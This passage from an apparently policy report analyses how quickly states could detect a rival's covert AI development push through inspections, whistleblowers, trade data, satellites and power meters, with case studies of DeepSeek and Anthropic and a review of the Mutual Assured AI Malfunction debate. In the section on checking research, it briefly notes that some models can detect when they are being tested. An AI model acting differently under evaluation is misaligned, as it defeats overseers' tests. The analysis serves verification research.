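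Secrecy is a harder problem, because an inspector in a data centre may learn about military work, customers' data or the design of a valuable model. Even small mistakes can cause disputes. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, IAEA inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna. The agency returned them on 26 May and said they contained nothing that compromised security, but Iran withdrew its approval of the two inspectors involved.

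Nuclear agreements protect sensitive information through managed access, in which the state can shield sensitive items as long as inspectors can still answer their question. States have agreed to short-notice visits to centrifuge halls, even though centrifuge designs are also closely guarded secrets. For data centres, Shavit suggests that an operator that won't admit inspectors could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the chips to a neutral site. This protects more information, but shipping adds to the delay. The draft treaty accepts the risk that verification could leak sensitive information, on the grounds that unrestricted development would be worse.

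A rival can also refuse inspections. An agreement could treat refusal as a violation, but a state can dispute that, as Iran's case shows. The UN nuclear agency first stopped inspections there for the safety of its staff. Iran later told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

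Governments knew within weeks that Iran had suspended cooperation, but 17 months after the bombing they still had no verified account of its uranium. A rival that closed its data centres to inspectors would also show immediately that something was wrong, but inspectors could not establish whether it had begun a dash until they got back in. A three-week run could finish while the two sides were still arguing about access.

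## Human sources, leaks and public traces

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and they may find little there if a rival advances quickly through software, which needs no new chips. A breakthrough can also require little computing. DeepSeek later disclosed that the final training of R1, the model that shook American stock markets in January 2025, took about 80 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Those chips would draw about half a megawatt, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site of that size has the same kind of outdoor cooling equipment as a hotel.

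Analysts then have to rely on people who know about the work and on the documents and public traces it leaves. The table lists these sources roughly in the order they could give warning.

| Evidence | When it would appear | What governs the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A spy already in place | At the planning stage | The spy's access, a safe way to report, and checks on the report |
| Staff movements | Weeks or months before the start, if the project needs new people | How closely analysts follow individual careers |
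| An insider who speaks up | At any time after planning begins | How many people know, what they fear, and who receives the tip |
| Worse service or higher prices | The day chips stop serving customers | How often someone measures the service |
| Publications that stop | Weeks or months after the start | How often the group used to publish |
| A model release | After the dash, if at all | The developer's plans |

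### Insiders and whistleblowers

How soon an outsider hears of a dash depends partly on how many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If N people know of a dash and each has a chance q of telling an outsider in any month, the chance that at least one does so within t months is

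1 − (1 − q)^(N × t)

With q set at one in a thousand for illustration, the chances are:

| People who know | Leak within three weeks | Leak within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 6% |
| 287 | 18% | 58% |
| 529 | 31% | 80% |
| 1,254 | 58% | 98% |

Colleagues often stay silent or speak up as a group, so the real chances could be quite different. Still, a leak is less likely if a state confines a dash to a small, vetted team. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams further, though managers and data-centre staff would probably remain.

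Even people who speak up may take too long to do so. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first tip within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If those who had not yet come forward were equally likely to do so each week, about 6% would have made a tip within three weeks and 24% within three months. Half of the first tips went to someone inside the organisation, so a foreign government would have heard even fewer. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years.

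Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers includes only people who succeeded in reporting something, and mostly famous ones, so it probably overstates how readily an ordinary employee would come forward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that AI staff might come forward sooner if they feared the project itself. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample acted partly for moral reasons. But employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their tip.

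A government can shorten this delay only by preparing before the dash. Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Such programmes can also build up a backlog. The SEC's programme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, and critics say its staff of 30 to 50 is far too small to sort the tips.

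### Spies and silence

A spy who already has access might report a dash before it begins, but recruiting one afterwards would probably take longer than the dash itself. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicts that Western agencies will find Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate than China finds Western ones, because leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state that watches its citizens closely.

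An early report can still take a long time to confirm. In autumn 1941 Soviet agents reported that British scientists thought an atomic bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected disinformation. Early in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had not seen those reports, noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. He wrote to Stalin about it that April. American physicists had begun holding back such papers in 1940, more than a year before Flyorov noticed.

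How long it takes to notice that a group has stopped publishing depends on how often it normally publishes. If its papers appear at random times at an average rate of r a month, a silence has to last about 3/r months before it would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. That is six weeks for a laboratory that publishes two papers a month. Papers already awaiting publication would keep appearing after a secret project began, which would lengthen the delay. Many American developers have also stopped publishing their best methods for commercial reasons, so silence is weak evidence of a secret project.

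### Staff, customers and releases

Koopmanschap and Barten list tracking where researchers work as one way to find hidden computing capacity. There are few enough researchers to track, but they change jobs often. If 5,000 researchers stay in a job for two years on average, about 200 move every month. An analyst would therefore have to look for clusters, such as 30 specialists in one field leaving for an employer that nobody can identify. A company that races ahead with its existing staff would produce no such cluster.

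A company that moves chips from serving customers to another use may have to slow its service, tighten usage limits or raise prices. Anyone with an account can time the responses every minute, so this is one of the few public signs that could appear on the day the chips are moved. A surge of users can have the same effects, however. On 6 February 2025, after R1 had brought such a surge, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers because it was short of servers. A project whose chips never served the public would cause no change in service.

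Model releases come last, and they may become rarer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate inside both companies about whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use. An achievement can still reveal an unreleased model. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, outsiders learned what the company's unreleased research version of Claude could do, but not how long it had been able to do it.

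### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test of public warning because so much had appeared before its release:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | A DeepSeek paper describing the reinforcement-learning method later used for R1 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, which anyone could try; DeepSeek said it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on hard mathematics tests |
| 26 December 2024 | The base model, V3, with a report putting its final training run at 2,048 chips and about $5.6 million |
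| 20 January 2025 | R1 itself, free to download |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

Investors reacted 68 days after the preview. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers, according to an article in *The Cipher Brief* quoted by AI Frontiers. The article infers that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research. The inference is weak because officials may have received warnings that they did not read or believe, and any such warnings would be secret.

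Almost all of the delay for outsiders came from analysing the signs, which were public and free, so a better satellite would not have helped. Many observers had judged China's progress by its limited access to chips, and AI Frontiers argues that governments should also track new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. That is sound advice for tracking a company like DeepSeek, which publishes its methods and wants attention. A secret project would publish no preview or paper, so public sources would probably give less warning of one than they did of DeepSeek.

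### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Outsiders also learned late how fast Anthropic was moving, even though the company cooperated with them. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company's public risk report described a marked speed-up that still fell short of doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

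METR, which saw the private version, published its estimate of a twofold speed-up on 5 November, 85 days after its access began. The faster trend began around October 2025, so the public waited roughly a year for an outside measurement. Part of that wait was unavoidable, because a change in trend shows up only after several new models. But METR could date unreleased models by when most employees got access to them, while outsiders had only launch dates. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that until then most details of the technology and its risks had come from the companies.

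The company's own documents were easy to misread. On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. An analyst who read only the safety report could have concluded that nothing had changed.

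Four days before Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, Cotra concluded that it had from METR's public report and the company's policy, without seeing the unredacted evidence. Leaks came later and were less exact. On 24 November Mills cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, but their accounts were mostly about internal debates and fears. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it had to disclose risks to investors, which a rival state's project would not have to do.

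### Checking research instead of chips

Scher examines 28 ways to verify a ban on some kinds of AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. An agreement could also give inspectors access to the research itself. For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reviews all research code and reports only possible violations. Such a system could raise an alarm within hours of a code change, but inspectors would need proof that it had examined all the code and had not been fooled.

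Interviews need little preparation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how loyal people are and how well they can lie. Scher supports funding research on lie detection but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

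Logs are harder to invent on short notice. Researchers need to record their ideas and experiments, so a project usually leaves meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs. Scher suggests requiring organisations to keep these records and hand over a selection on request. He considers this easier to arrange than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. The detection delay would depend on how often inspectors asked. He also proposes regular tests of a rival's models, because a jump in ability with no matching rise in compute would point to new methods. Inspectors would need access to the models, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

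Human sources, leaks and public traces would not reliably expose a small secret cluster. Scher calls the tiny clusters behind many past innovations "effectively undetectable". Much of that work needed about 10^21 operations, which eight H100s running at 40% of peak performance could complete in under four days. Today such projects also need scarce experts, who might talk. Scher warns that once AI systems can do the research, these projects will need only chips.

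A secret group would still have to test its ideas at scale, and it might want to use large, monitored clusters to do so. Scher proposes that inspectors review training on these clusters for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors could detect a new method this way only once the group scaled it up, which could be long after the group discovered it. They would also miss a group that had its own large hidden site.

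### Deception

Human sources can lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States cited the claim in early 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. Curveball exaggerated a capability, but according to AI Frontiers, a state that fears sabotage would be tempted to make its AI look less advanced than it is.

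As a rough illustration, suppose a dash begins in 1% of months, a source would report half of all dashes, and false or planted reports arrive in 2% of quiet months. A report then raises the chance of a dash from 1% to about 20%, while a month without a report lowers it only to about 0.5%. A single report is therefore a good reason to order a satellite image or request an inspection, but not enough for a finding. Confirming a dash requires evidence that the same people could not have fabricated, and there may be none if the dash is in software on existing chips.

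## Whether monitoring can keep pace with a dash

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter AI dashes called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that could give its owner overwhelming power. The threat would not deter a rival that expects to finish before anyone notices, so the argument over the proposal is largely about how quickly states can detect a dash.

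### What each side assumes

Hendrycks's main example of a project worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human help. He wrote that this "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage" (quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). He assumes both that the recursion would last long enough to catch and that outsiders could tell it was under way.

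In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that monitoring can keep pace with a dash. He expects progress to come in rapid bursts, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within "minutes, hours, or days". He also thinks that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to how close a rival is, and that foreign analysts have too much to follow because there are at least a dozen American developers, some with many sites. A government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a dash when the rival was only building a national cloud service, or miss a new model design altogether.

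In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI progress with a nuclear attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI research advances in small steps, none of which clearly crosses a line.

MIRI's essay sets conditions for a workable red line, the action that triggers the threat. The rival must be unable to reach the dangerous capability without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to see it cross. MIRI thinks automated research fails as a red line because acceptable uses, such as AI systems writing software, are only a short step from a decisive advantage. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, though it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

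In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to David Abecassis's essay for MIRI, which they read as arguing that a recursion could take only days to weeks. They answer that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If those projections prove too optimistic, they say, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce earlier red lines. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal.

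Daley's test for all these claims is that a finding counts as a warning only if it comes before the rival has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants chips to produce evidence during training and inspectors to be able to challenge a suspicious site quickly.

### Four dashes against the clock

The table applies Daley's test to four kinds of dash. Each delay is the time from the change to a confirmed finding, based on the average figures in the sections on each means of monitoring. Satellite images and trade figures get an extra week for analysis and confirmation. Where the rival allows a visit on a day's notice, the visit replaces that week. The training run is 10^26 operations at 40% of peak performance.

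| Dash | First sign | Quickest unilateral means | Quickest cooperative means | Time to completion | Does the finding come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | Cleared land | Satellite images: 12 days at a place already watched | The same images, then a visit: 6 days | At least a year from bare ground | Yes, if analysts know where to look |
| Large delivery of chips (81,000 H100-equivalents) | A jump in a supplier's exports | Taiwanese trade figures: 30 days on average, 45 at most | Reports from the chips: a day after they start, or 20 to 92 days after shipment | 37 to 109 days after shipment | Usually without consent; yes with it |
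| Existing cluster switched to a training run | A regular pulse in the site's power | Heat images: weeks, and weak evidence | Power meter, then a visit: about a day | 18 days at a site like Horinger; 31 hours at one 14 times larger | Not without consent; yes with it, but very late at the larger site |
| Automated research on unchanged chips | A faster rise in the models' abilities | Insiders or model releases: no dependable figure | Evaluators inside the developer: about four months | Four months to a year for three years' progress, by modelling | Not without consent; with it, only if the dash is slow |

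Monitors have the most time when a rival builds on a new site. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI. If half of them are usable, an analyst sees the clearing after 4.5 days on average, and a week of checking brings the total to about 12 days. But cleared land could become a warehouse, and the cooling equipment that identifies a data center is installed after the roof. Epoch AI assumes by default that operations start 150 days after the roof is finished, so useful warning may be five months at most. A state that photographed the whole country once a year would have only a 41% chance of photographing an unlisted site during those 150 days, or 82% with two sweeps a year. A rival that already has an empty hall may need only the three months it takes to install servers.

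Whether monitoring detects a chip delivery before the training run ends depends on how quickly the rival installs the chips. After the usual three months of installation and 18 days of training, the run would end on day 109, long after the trade figures came out. If the rival installed the chips in 19 days, as xAI did at Colossus, the run would end on day 37, a week after the average finding but eight days before the slowest.

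Chips from the rival's own factories don't cross a border, so the first outside sign may be the heat they give off once they start running. If a thermal satellite looked at the site every day, an analyst would have a finding about nine days after the chips started, halfway through the 18-day run. The analyst would know only that the building was running, not what the chips were doing.

If a rival switches existing chips to a training run, outsiders can detect almost nothing, because the steady heat of a training site also fits many ordinary ones. With a power meter, inspectors could detect the switch within about 90 minutes if they reset the meter's running total every day. If they then needed a day's notice to enter a site 14 times the size of Horinger, they would arrive 25.5 hours after the switch, when the run was 82% complete. If they already worked at the site and could enter any building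 on two hours' notice, the run would be only 11% complete when they entered. At Horinger, a day's notice would be quick enough, since the run would be just 6% complete when they arrived. These figures rely on simulations by Kimpson and colleagues and assume that the training run has a regular pulse in its power use, which reinforcement learning may lack.

### How long it takes to notice faster research

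The best evidence on automated research is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which used test results, staffing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Suppose evaluators repeated such a study back to back, and in each round could detect only changes that happened before it began. A change would happen on average halfway through one round and be found at the end of the next, so the mean delay would be 38.5 + 77 days, or about 116 days. That is nearly as long as the shortest software dash in the table. If only half the rounds produced clear results, the mean delay would be about 193 days.

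METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about how to combine it. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling lies near the middle of that range, so whether the threshold was met could depend on the analysis.

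Standing access would at least save the time needed to arrange each study. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" because the company could not publish everything relevant to safety. But METR is a nonprofit from Anthropic's own country, while a rival government would be admitting foreign officials who could learn how to copy its most valuable research.

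### How the arguments fare

Hendrycks's estimate that a dash would take months is plausible. In Davidson and Houlden's model, even after AI fully automates research, there is only about a 40% chance of making three years' progress within four months. METR found a doubling of pace, which is also far from a takeoff in hours. Hendrycks's claim that outsiders would notice is much weaker, because automated research could run for half a year in the same buildings on the same amount of electricity. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply mostly defends how long the process would last. To make a dash visible, they propose transparency, which requires the rival's consent.

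Arnold's objection therefore holds for software research and, without consent, for a change of use. He is too pessimistic about construction and imported chips, where observers usually have weeks or months to spare. Chip counts are also more useful than he suggests, because a government can use them to work out how often it has to look.

If research speeds up gradually, detection delay has no start date until someone sets a threshold, and Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to tell when a developer has crossed one.

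MIRI's earlier red lines match what outsiders can see, because construction and chip deliveries are the dashes that satellites and trade records detect best. But a ban on new concentrations of chips does nothing about clusters that already exist. A government can calculate how large an existing cluster may be before monitoring becomes too slow:

largest safe cluster = f × operations / (speed × share of peak × detection delay)

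Here f is the part of the run that may be complete when the finding comes, and speed is one chip's peak rate. For a run of 10^26 operations, with f at one half and chips running at 40% of peak, monthly inspections with a week of checking have a longest delay of 37 days, so no cluster should exceed about 20,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Horinger. Weekly inspections with a week of checking would allow about 52,000, and a power meter with a day's notice for inspectors about 690,000. The limit has to apply to the combined total of all sites that can share one run, because a rival could otherwise link several small ones.

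Barnett and Scher note that countries could lengthen breakout times by improving visibility and by reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure, which could include shrinking clusters. Another option is to replace general-purpose chips with inference-only chips that can't be switched to training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to four years. Owners could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at it.

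MIRI also argues that the original proposal is circular. States are supposed to gain transparency by threatening sabotage, but the threat needs a red line they can monitor, and monitoring automated research would require that transparency first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with what each state can see on its own and develop into agreed verification. The timings suggest that this could work if the first red lines concern new sites and large chip purchases. The two sides are closer on this point than their essays suggest, since Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines may be necessary.

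Whether a rival would ever agree to the next step is a harder question. Daley assumes that both governments want warning badly enough to accept some monitoring. He points out that a state that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to help others anticipate it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes that such a lead is possible, so the meters and resident inspectors that are quick enough to catch a change of use may be hardest to obtain in the situation the proposal describes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to cooperate, an idea no government has tested.

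### Using one source to direct another

A government can sometimes reach a finding faster by using a broad, cheap source to choose where to point a narrow, expensive one. Suppose Taiwan's server exports to a rival double in one month. The export figures don't show where the servers went, but analysts can list the data halls that are close to completion. If 20 of the 633 large data centres in China fit that description, photographing them daily for a month takes 600 images. Photographing all 633 every five days would take about 3,800 over the same month.

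If half the images are usable, the smaller list also cuts the average wait for a usable one from 7.5 days to 1.5. With one false alarm per hundred images, analysts would have six to investigate instead of 38.

In this example, analysts can conclude about 32 days after shipment that the rival has bought many chips and has a hall ready for them. The trade figures take 23 days, the image 1.5 days and the analysis a week. If the analysts waited to see the cooling fans running, they would need about 106 days, assuming the usual three months of installation and an image every five days. The earlier finding is less certain because the servers may be going somewhere else.

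A tip may be the only thing that prompts an analyst to look for an unlisted site. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases. An insider who names a town can reduce the search from a whole country to a few hundred square kilometres.

Combining sources can also slow detection if a government waits for them to agree. Suppose two independent sources each take 20 days on average to reveal a change, with random waiting times that follow an exponential distribution. A government that acts on whichever comes first waits 10 days on average, while one that requires both waits 30. If each source gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, acting on either gives a false alarm in about 2% of checks, and requiring both gives one in 0.01%. A sensible compromise is to let either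 source trigger an inexpensive next step, such as ordering an image, and to require both before declaring a finding.

If a quick second check follows, the first source should be set to miss as little as possible. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust their telemetry classifier's threshold without retraining it, accepting more false alarms to catch more training.

The second check, after a meter alarm, has to be faster than the dash. At a site 14 times the size of Horinger, a satellite that passes once a day would need 1.5 days on average to get a usable image, which is longer than the 31-hour run. The image would probably show an unchanged roof. Chip telemetry or an inspector already at the site would take minutes or hours.

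Separate sources also have to rule out different innocent explanations. As a rough illustration, suppose that imports jump 80% of the time during a dash and 10% of the time in an ordinary month, so a jump multiplies the odds of a dash by eight. Suppose also that a new data hall filling up multiplies them by five, and an insider's report by 25. Starting from a 1% chance of a dash, the jump and the hall raise it to 29%, and the report raises it to 91%.

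That calculation assumes the sources err independently. But an ordinary commercial expansion would produce both the imports and the new hall, so once analysts know about one, the other adds much less than a factor of five. The insider is more valuable because they can say what the chips are for. If the insider's report was planted, however, the chance falls back to 29% or lower.

Cross-checking also makes monitoring harder to negotiate. Daley warns that even narrow compliance data can reveal a rival's development schedule when combined with satellite images and data on electricity use, hiring and shipments. A government that fears this will agree to share less, and the other side will then ask for more access to make up for the missing data. Daley proposes designing each monitoring channel so that it provides only the information needed to answer the agreed question and lets the inspected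 state check what left the site. He says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.
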